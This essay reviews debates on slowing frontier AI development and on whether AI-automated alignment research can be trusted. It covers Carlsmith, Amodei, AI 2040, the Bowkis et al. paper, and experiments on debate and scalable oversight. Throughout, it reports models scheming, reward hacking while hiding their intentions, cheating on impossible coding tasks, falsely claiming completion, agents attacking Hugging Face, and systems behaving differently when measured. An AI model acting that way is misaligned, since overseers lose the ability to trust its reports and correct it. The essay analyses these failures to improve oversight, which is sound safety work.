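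OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so a leading company can interrupt its work when something has plainly gone wrong. It may be much harder to stop for a danger that isn't yet visible. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he thinks he would notice if he were wrong.

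The effect of a slowdown also depends on what a company stops. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse but do little about the capability loop, which runs on the models that companies use internally.

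### Pacing and Plan A

A careful company that is ahead can slow down on its own until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A three-month lead gives it three months for the research. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone, but then it has no say over the most dangerous systems. Slowing down for longer than the lead requires several developers to do so together.

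Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not stop. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what could go wrong. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach people much about alignment, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time for alignment.

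His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same.

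In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. A deal that bound China would answer the objection that China might not stop, but Amodei also gives the benefits of AI as a reason to continue.

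The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much longer delay. It is a detailed scenario called "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, developers would have created superintelligence in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments intervene and delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

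Rodriguez and Cox, writing for 80,000 Hours, say the plan centres on a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions. The deal would give them a decade to solve alignment and spread power over the technology widely, while keeping the whole process reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers", and Rodriguez and Cox say the economy would still roughly double every year.

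Both plans need political leaders to act on a danger that many of them don't yet take seriously. One reader of the AI 2040 announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's whole picture by 2028, including the idea that AI and relations with China are one problem. The same reader asked why a government that believed this would leave superintelligence in private hands. Carlsmith answers this kind of doubt by noting that political will can change fast. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people in the Second World War.

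### Whether rivals would slow down too

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and an eventual risk of 10% if neither rushes.

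What the country should do also depends on how much it cares who wins. Suppose it values a world led by itself at 1, one led by its rival at 0.5, one shaped by both at 0.75, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to get there first. Then its expected outcomes are:

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The country goes slowly** | 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
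| **The country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35 |

The country should match its rival's pace, whether the rival goes slowly or rushes. With these numbers, going slowly is the better bet if the country thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. It needs some evidence that its rival will go slowly, but not certainty. Carlsmith also warns that expecting the other side to cheat can be self-fulfilling.

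A leader who doesn't believe in the danger would put different numbers in the table. If rushing carried only a 5% risk, and waiting together reduced it to 1%, the country's expected value would be 0.95 if it rushed alone and about 0.74 in a shared slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. In the same month, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't slow development, but it could give each side some of the evidence it would need about the other.

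### How long an agreement could last

Even if the leading developers stop, others can catch up. Carlsmith considers a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power. If better algorithms keep halving the power needed for a given performance every eight months, the rogue draws level after

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

With a hundredth of the power, it takes about 53 months. These figures are uncertain because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which puts the first figure anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on algorithms and they would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI researchers could speed it up again.

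An agreement can restrict chips much more easily than research on algorithms. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit these data centres, and countries could even agree to build them where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down. A small team improving algorithms in secret leaves far fewer traces. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union could run a huge biological weapons programme for years despite signing a treaty against it, because the treaty had no effective means of verification. He adds that surveillance thorough enough to find every secret AI project would itself be frightening.

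Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He expects that relying on biologically enhanced humans to do the research would take more than a decade, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. An agreement that lasts a few years is therefore useful mainly to people willing to let AI do much of the research.

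It is also hard to agree on when development may resume. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a neutral regulator, which approves the next system without passing the company's secrets to competitors. The United States and China have no regulator that both would trust with such secrets. If American developers explained to an international body exactly how their next model works, they would have to expect the explanation to reach Chinese developers, who might use it in a secret project. Zvi's account of the embedded evaluators suggests that sharing secrets is difficult even between parties on friendly terms. He says the companies let evaluators in but don't give them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

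Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. The surest way to stop every other project is for one country, or one merged international project, to become strong enough to enforce a ban, but whoever controls that country or project might abuse its power. Democracies could also lose their lead if they slow down more than authoritarian states do. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while countries negotiate a slowdown. That might preserve the lead, but it gives China another reason to see the slowdown as a way of keeping it behind.

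Because of these drawbacks, Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should work only on restraint. If an agreement might fail after three years, somebody needs to have made progress on alignment by then.

### Decker's objection that research needs contact with new systems

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that a pause for alignment research would achieve anything. He compares alignment to aviation safety. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They learn that metal fatigue in an engine caused one crash, require inspections, and go on to the next problem. Nobody works on how to keep flying saucers from crashing, because nobody has built one. Similarly, he says, people who wrote about AI in the 2000s correctly saw that it might do things they didn't want, but they imagined a program written line by line and didn't anticipate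 machine learning.

A reader of Decker's post replied that AI 2040 would slow development only after AI systems had become quite capable. Researchers would then study those systems and use them as assistants, rather than theorise about unknown machines. If later systems come from the same training methods, some of the lessons should carry over. Amodei argues similarly that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 but isn't now. He and Decker agree that alignment researchers need capable models to work on, but Amodei thinks researchers already have them.

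This reply works well against a pause with nothing to study, but it is less complete against a very long one. Researchers who stop at one level of capability will learn a great deal in the first year and probably less in the fifth, when the remaining problems may appear only in stronger systems. That favours going slowly over stopping, because each small step gives researchers something new to study. But each step also brings them closer to a system too dangerous to make a mistake with. The comparison with aviation fails at that point, because a plane crash leaves investigators alive to learn from it, and a mistake with such a system might not.

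Decker also objects that slowing the leaders lets other companies catch up, and that companies trying to overtake may take bigger risks. He would prefer a monopoly held by the present leaders, who are at least reasonably concerned about safety. The same reader answered that AI 2040 would slow every project and monitor all newly made computing hardware. Decker's objection would fail if this worked but hold if it slowed only the companies that were already careful, so it depends on whether the agreement can be enforced.

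### When to stop waiting

Delay has drawbacks even if everyone complies. People die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and humanity stays exposed to other catastrophes it might prevent. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive now, finds that they should generally accept a delay of at most a few years. In Bostrom's analysis, how fast the risk from AI is falling matters more than how high it is.

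Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to defend a longer delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both dangers, another year of waiting would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Suppose that risk starts at 20% and falls by three points in the first year of a slowdown, one in the second, and half a point in the third. Someone who counted only present lives would stop after the second year, while someone who cared mainly about humanity's whole future would keep going.

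Carlsmith thinks this supports years of delay, and perhaps quite a bit more. It also counts against insisting on a formal proof of safety, since waiting for one could expose people to more danger than it removed. But nobody can measure how much the risk falls each year, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about when to end the delay.

Alignment research has enough time if the safety range keeps growing at least as fast as the capability frontier. Developers could track a rough sign of this that is easier to observe: how long researchers take to find, understand and fix a new model's serious alignment failures, compared with how long the company takes to produce the next model. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every four months and needs eight months to deal with the failures of each one. It falls four months further behind with every model. If the eight months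 shrank to three and stayed there over several generations, even as the models became harder to check, the company would have good evidence that it was going slowly enough.

Embedded evaluators would be better placed than the company to keep this record, because the company would benefit from a short delay. The evaluators should include failures found after the company has declared a model safe, since a team that stops looking will also report quick results. Before each training run, safety researchers could write down which failures they expect, and the evaluators could count the ones nobody predicted. A falling count would suggest that people were learning how such models behave, while another surprise on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would be a reason to slow down further. A developer would still need separate evidence that its models weren't scheming before treating a good record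 as permission to speed up.

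## Whether humans can tell sound alignment research from unsound

Slowing down gives researchers more time, but the time is useful only if people can recognise good alignment research. It is easy to check whether a new training method raises a model's score on an honesty test, for example, but much harder to check whether the test measures honesty.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate what he calls "number go up" research by checking whether some measured quantity improved. A lot of capability research works this way, and so does some alignment research. For example, researchers can train a model to flatter its users less and then count how often it still flatters them.

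In "normal science", researchers judge whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next, and no single number settles these questions. Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at this because they can keep correcting their ideas through experiments and can reliably check mathematical proofs. Fields without these advantages tend to do worse. Economists, for instance, can rarely run controlled experiments. One of his alignment examples is a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model kept reward hacking but hid its intentions. People can argue about what this means, but they can also repeat the experiment and test rival explanations.

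Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when people can only think about the question and argue. His standard examples are philosophy and predictions about the far future. In alignment, he includes proposals for overseeing systems that don't exist yet, and safety cases that combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. The label depends on how people can check the research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast counts as conceptual if people have to act on it before they learn whether it was right, as they would with a safety case for a superintelligence.

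Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds and more worried about conceptual research. People have argued about philosophy for a long time without agreeing on many answers. They agree somewhat more on which philosophical work is good, and that might be enough to train an AI to do work of that quality. However, alignment researchers disagree even about which existing alignment research is good, so a developer who wants an AI as good as the top human experts has to decide whose list of experts to use.

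### How experiments could help with the arguments

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems doing empirical research will make it possible to automate conceptual research too. Alignment researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine the systems they study more directly than neuroscientists can examine the brain. With a lot of AI labour, they could test many ways of evaluating research and keep the ones that work.

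People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or how it was produced, and most combine the two. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow the equations or find out who wrote and reviewed it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because he doubts that Bob could make up such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

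To get better at checking the work itself, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeed with one form of help and fail with another, the researchers learn which form is better without having to judge any string theory themselves. Similarly, they could train an AI only on data up to some date and test which methods get it to forecast later events accurately.

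Experiments can also show how far to trust the AI. Suppose people can grade answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how well it would do on level 3. This won't work on a scheming model that manipulates the results, but Carlsmith thinks people could learn a great deal this way about models that aren't scheming.

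All these experiments use questions with known answers to learn about questions without them. Carlsmith's plan looks good if evaluation methods that work on string theory also work on safety cases. But a string theorist can eventually tell the physicists whether they were right, and nobody can do that for a new argument that a superintelligence is safe.

### How safety research could mislead without sabotage

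In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that, because of this gap, leaving alignment research to AI systems could end in catastrophe even if none of those systems is scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. This produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. The plan could fail through sabotage. It could also fail because people and agents find no way to align the next system, but people would then know they had failed and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a failure that nobody notices, in which the research looks convincing and the estimated risk is low, but both are wrong.

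Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI is aligned, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.
2. So researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and weaker models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave.
3. Somebody must then judge what the proxies show about the real system. This is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task of the kind Leike described, and people tend to get such tasks wrong in systematic ways.
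4. An AI that learns the task from human feedback will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
5. In most fields, later experiments would expose such errors. In alignment, developers may build and deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. It is hard to define what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but people rarely misidentify one. They more often misjudge what a body of research shows. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

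Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine work involves judgement, which may make it hard for people to keep the fuzzy tasks for themselves and give agents only clear ones. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, and what counts as a failure. Each decision seems minor, but it affects the results that people later use to judge whether the model is safe.

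The paper cites figures from AI companies as evidence that models already do flawed work on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures support the claim that models cut corners under pressure, but they don't show that the errors get past reviewers, since somebody caught them. The paper also says that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The worry is about harder work, where nobody could measure such a rate.

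### Why AI errors could be harder to spot than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains unnoticed errors, but give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find.

Training optimises AI research for human approval much more strongly than anything does for human research. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 100 errors and miss 100. If training then eliminates exactly the errors they caught, the model still makes 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones, and equally skilled reviewers catch 18 of these and miss 82.

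The research has improved, since 82 errors get through review instead of 100. But reviewers now find only 18 errors, down from 100, so they may think the research is more than five times as good. The share of errors they catch has fallen from half to less than a fifth. Their approval has become a much worse guide to quality, even though the model never tried to deceive anyone.

AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. For example, an agent might write a test for scheming and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the filename can tell that it is being tested. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but models can pick up much subtler clues.

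The agents' work will also be more correlated than human work because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as a reader pointed out to Leike. Human reviewers also share biases, so many of them may miss the same mistake.

The volume of research makes unsound work harder to detect. Reviewers under pressure to read more papers will read each one less carefully, and in a larger body of evidence, papers can depend on one another in more ways. There is a further danger once agents design the measures of success as well as trying to score better on them, because every later project that uses a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

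Finally, aligning a superintelligence might require arguments that people can't follow. Better reviewing wouldn't help much with those. Developers could refuse to rely on such arguments, but then they might have to reject the only correct solution.

These are good reasons to expect AI and human research to differ, but they don't establish by how much. AI systems could also be better than people at some things that reduce errors, such as replicating every experiment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* concludes only that AI research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research.

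### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that AI agents produce ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next system is not scheming. The papers might all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave. If people overlook this, they will be too confident that the system is not scheming.

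The paper gives no numbers for this case, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the odds that the system is scheming start at even, and a paper is always reassuring when the system is safe but only half the time when it is scheming. Each reassuring paper then halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers will be reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The chance of ten reassuring papers about a scheming system is then

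0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.201,

and the probability that the system is scheming, given the ten papers, is

0.201 / (1 + 0.201) ≈ 17%.

People who treat the papers as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170. A hundred more papers of the same kind would leave the risk at about 17%, because they would all be reassuring for the same bad reason. The ten safeguards with a common weakness have a similar problem, but the papers also affect what people believe about the danger and may lead them to remove the safeguards.

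It would help if the papers rested on different assumptions. The table keeps the 20% chance for each assumption and treats the assumptions as independent.

| What the ten papers rest on | Remaining probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| No doubtful assumption | 0.1% |
| Five assumptions, with two papers on each | 1% |
| Two assumptions, with five papers on each | 5% |
| One assumption, with ten papers on it | 17% |

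Testing the assumption would also help. If testing reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the original ten papers would leave a risk of about 2%. One good experiment on the shared assumption could therefore reduce the risk more than any number of further papers that rely on it. An institution that rewards agents for the number of papers they write would favor the further papers over the experiment.

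But people may not know what the papers have in common. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem to. The dependence can also appear suddenly. For instance, many papers may assume that a model can't interfere with its own training, and they would all fail if a new model learned to do so. People could base the assessment on a few key papers instead, but then they would have to trust whoever chose them, and that might be another agent.

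A reader of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* compared this to the pricing of mortgage-related investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts estimated how likely the investments were to fail together using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their mathematics was fine, but however carefully they worked within the model, it would not have shown them that the data came from the wrong kind of period. Safety engineers can map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, for example with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, but these help only with the dependencies that somebody thought to include.

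Another reader thought that the paper gives too much weight to overconfidence and too little to bad evidence. People who know that a lot of AI research is poor will trust all of it less, so millions of AI papers might change their beliefs only as much as thousands of human ones would. On this view, automation would mostly be disappointing, since people would stay close to their earlier beliefs.

This is plausible, and a disappointing result is much safer than a misleading one. But it matters how people discount the research. Suppose they let each reassuring paper reduce the odds of scheming by only 10%, instead of half. After ten papers they would put the risk at about 26%, which is more cautious than the correct 17%. After 66 papers they would be down to 0.1% again, and the true figure would still be about 17%. So trusting each paper less isn't enough if agents can keep writing more. People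 have to limit how much all the papers together can reassure them, which requires knowing what the papers have in common.

### Training on easier tasks

If people can't recognise good judgement on a task, they can't train an AI by rewarding good judgement. They could instead train the AI on a similar task that they can check, and hope that what it learns carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. A model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about why models lie.

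They see two problems with this. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will become good at predicting the results of bad tests. And to find out whether the skill carried over, somebody has to judge the new experiments, which people couldn't do well enough to begin with.

Some people expect that training AI on a growing number of checkable tasks will improve its judgement in general. They might say that models already write well, though there is no formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people are good at recognising good writing, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. This explanation removes one piece of evidence for the optimistic view but doesn't show that the view is false.

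Carlsmith's experiment with levels of difficulty could provide better evidence. If models that learned from easy problems kept doing well on harder ones across many subjects, it would be reasonable to expect them to do well on problems that were somewhat harder still. Extending this to problems that people can't mark would still be a guess, because those problems may differ from the others in more than difficulty. A theory of how training generalises would make the guess much safer, but as Pachocki admits, no satisfactory theory exists.

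### Helping people judge with AI

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Many versions break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim will have a weak point and that the opposing debater will find it, so the judge would only have to examine that point.

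Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people break up a hard question about alignment, some of the parts still need judgement. Experts could disagree, for example, about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next AI system. Breaking up the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment.

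Judgements about the parts must also be combined into a judgement about the whole. Debate works best on a claim that rests on a chain of deductions, because one wrong step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain judgements that depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, a judge could evaluate every paper correctly and still not know whether the remaining risk was 0.1% or 17%.

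Carlsmith is also unsure how far these methods can go. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI debates about it. But his plan at first only needs experts to judge research at about their own level, which should be much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

Recent experiments on debate give some support to both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, one true and one false. The researchers collected 507 human decisions across all their experiments. In the main experiment, debate raised the judges' accuracy from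 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when judges questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer.

This is encouraging, because the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. But random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is far below what a safety assessment would need. The experimenters also asked some judges about a related claim instead of the one debated. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting among several people was the most accurate, at 65.3%.

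Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which may have been chance. When several similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave way more often when they were wrong. This fits the worry about correlated errors and suggests that developers should not rely on copies of one model to check research.

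*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at when debate works. One AI proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Those judges also checked much less for themselves when there was a critic, and treated its claims as testimony.

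Human reviewers could make the same mistake. A reviewer who uses an AI critic on a difficult paper may find more errors, or she may stop looking for them herself. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique helped almost as much as a full debate, which would make the method cheaper to run. They tested only problems whose answers a computer can check, and they caution against assuming that the result holds for work without clear-cut answers.

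The size of the gap in ability between the judge and the AI matters too. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one, and measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating system. A chess player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. This supports Clymer's preference for small steps from one generation to the next, though more steps would then be needed.

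Newer methods may work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that early debate experiments often failed to beat simple baselines. It proposes that AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This seems promising when such a point exists, but there may not be one when two systems disagree about a safety assessment because they weigh many pieces of evidence differently.

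Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues describe two studies of this from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, it made models better at mathematics, but the models also learned to exploit the weaknesses of the AI that judged them. This is a form of optimising for approval, which people designed debate partly to prevent.

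### Human science has the same problems

One reply, also made to Wentworth's argument, is that human alignment researchers face the same difficulties. They too study proxies, share assumptions and write papers to please reviewers, so if nobody can judge safety research, humans can't solve alignment without AI either.

Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter, because people usually have better reason to trust a human colleague's motives than an AI's. The reply is therefore strongest as an argument against building superintelligence on the basis of anyone's assurances, human or AI. That conclusion is closer to MIRI's than to Carlsmith's.

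Another reply is that science makes progress despite bad judgement. Physicists were wrong about the aether, but they found out. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and say this works because scientists can try things, fail and revise their ideas. It works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is harder to test a hypothesis conclusively. Mistakes in alignment research could also kill people, unlike the mistake about the aether.

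Alignment researchers can do much of their work as other scientists do, by testing methods on current models and dropping the ones that fail. The record of other sciences is good evidence that they will learn a lot about those models, but much weaker evidence that they can correctly judge whether a method will work on the first AI system able to take over.

A reader who works on verifying robots and other physical AI systems thought people can supervise more of the problem than the paper suggests. Engineers in his field measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered, and have systematic ways to find the kinds of situation they missed. These methods would turn part of one vague judgement about safety into something people can count. He admitted that they would not help with correlated evidence or show that a test is relevant to alignment. He thought the hardest remaining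 problem was a system that behaves differently because it is being measured.

Another reader objected that the paper treats alignment research as a series of safety tests. He thought most people hope that AI systems will build a whole theory of alignment from the ground up. Such a theory would help if it came with proofs that people or computers could check. But a proof starts from assumptions about the system, and someone still has to judge whether a real AI satisfies them. A theory full of unfamiliar concepts could make that judgement harder.

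Carlsmith's point about commercial demand also applies here. Companies want AI systems that can choose business strategies and look for cures for cancer. It can take years to learn whether an idea in these fields was good, so companies have a reason to get better at judging such ideas sooner.

But the help may come too late. A company whose AI systems are rapidly improving one another may automate capability research first and biology much later. By the time it has learned to evaluate AI biologists, it may have little time left for alignment, or its systems may be more likely to scheme. Good judgement on tasks that are hard to check may also emerge only in much more powerful models, as a skill carried over from training on checkable tasks. In that case, the dangerous models would exist before the research meant to make them safe.

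### Wei Dai's asymmetry

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more basic problem in reply to Carlsmith's essay. People can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by how much money AI earns, and later by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, but they can evaluate alignment only by their own judgement, which may be faulty. Capability researchers can also recover from nearly any failure and try again, while alignment researchers might not be able to.

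Dai concludes that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research. If so, the difference comes from the problems themselves, and working harder on automated alignment won't change it. Carlsmith replied that he basically agrees and thinks this is very possible. Lermen's argument that capability gains are easier to score also suggests this, but Dai's argument doesn't depend on the tests researchers have now.

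The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't show how far alignment research would fall behind or how long developers would have to wait for it to catch up. More effort can narrow the gap even if it can't close it.

Dai also argues that, since nobody has an accepted way to estimate this risk, the people who worry about it least will push capabilities forward fastest. He thinks society can deal with this only by slowing them down, through laws or social pressure. Carlsmith agrees that laws and norms will probably be important. So they support much the same policy on restraint, though Carlsmith is more hopeful about what AI researchers could do with the time gained.

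### Tests on research with known answers

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that human scientists finished after an AI's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the answer but the AI hasn't seen it. Experimenters could give an agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from a half-finished project and compare its continuation with what the human team did. They could also ask non-experts to solve the problem with the AI's help, and see which ways of working together lead to the right answer.

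Experimenters could test how well agents combine evidence by asking them to forecast groups of events that depend on one another, such as recessions in countries that trade heavily with each other. An agent that treated the events as independent would badly underestimate the chance that they all happen together. Another test would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, looks for them. This would show which errors get past reviewers, but people would probably hide familiar kinds of error, so the test could miss the unfamiliar mistakes that AI systems make on their own.

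A convincing result would take a lot of cases. If reviewers judged 300 finished projects without a mistake, experimenters could be about 95% confident that the error rate on such projects was below 1%. With only 30 projects, they could be equally confident only that it was below about 10%. Alignment is a young field and may not have hundreds of finished projects with clear answers, so most of the cases would have to come from other sciences.

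Another problem is that finished research covers only questions that somebody has found a way to answer. No test built from it can include the questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which nobody has found a way to answer.

Experimenters could partly get around this by sorting the finished questions by how long scientists took to settle them, since some took one experiment and others took decades of argument. If people with AI help did about as well on the slow questions as on the quick ones, that would be evidence for Carlsmith's hope that good methods carry over to conceptual research. If they did steadily worse on slower questions but stayed just as confident, deferral would have the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and developers would have found out before relying on deferral.

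## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

AI agents can already do some alignment research well, at least when a computer can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the clearest success so far, from an experiment with ten known alignment failures.

### Ten failures that a computer can score

All ten failures could occur in an ordinary chatbot. In deception, a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. In prompt injection, it follows an instruction hidden in a document it is reading. The other eight are sycophancy, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

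After four agents had surveyed the existing research, five others running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper explaining it, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submit the result for scoring. It could read the other agents' results and reuse their code. It had to finish the paper before seeing the score, so it couldn't make up a justification afterward. The rules also banned copying a stronger model's behaviour, so any improvement had to come from the method.

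Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. If a model scored b on a benchmark before training and s afterward, and a perfect score is 1, then training closed a fraction

(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap. A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of it. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. Suppose a method closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 8% on a third. The ordinary average is 36%, but the geometric mean is

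(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.08)^(1/3) ≈ 27%,

and it would be zero if the third benchmark hadn't improved at all. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others.

An agent could still have found a method that improved the benchmarks without fixing the failure, so Chen and colleagues added two checks. The first was a hidden benchmark, which tested for the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, the agents worked with ordinary text, while the hidden benchmark had the model operate software tools. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model.

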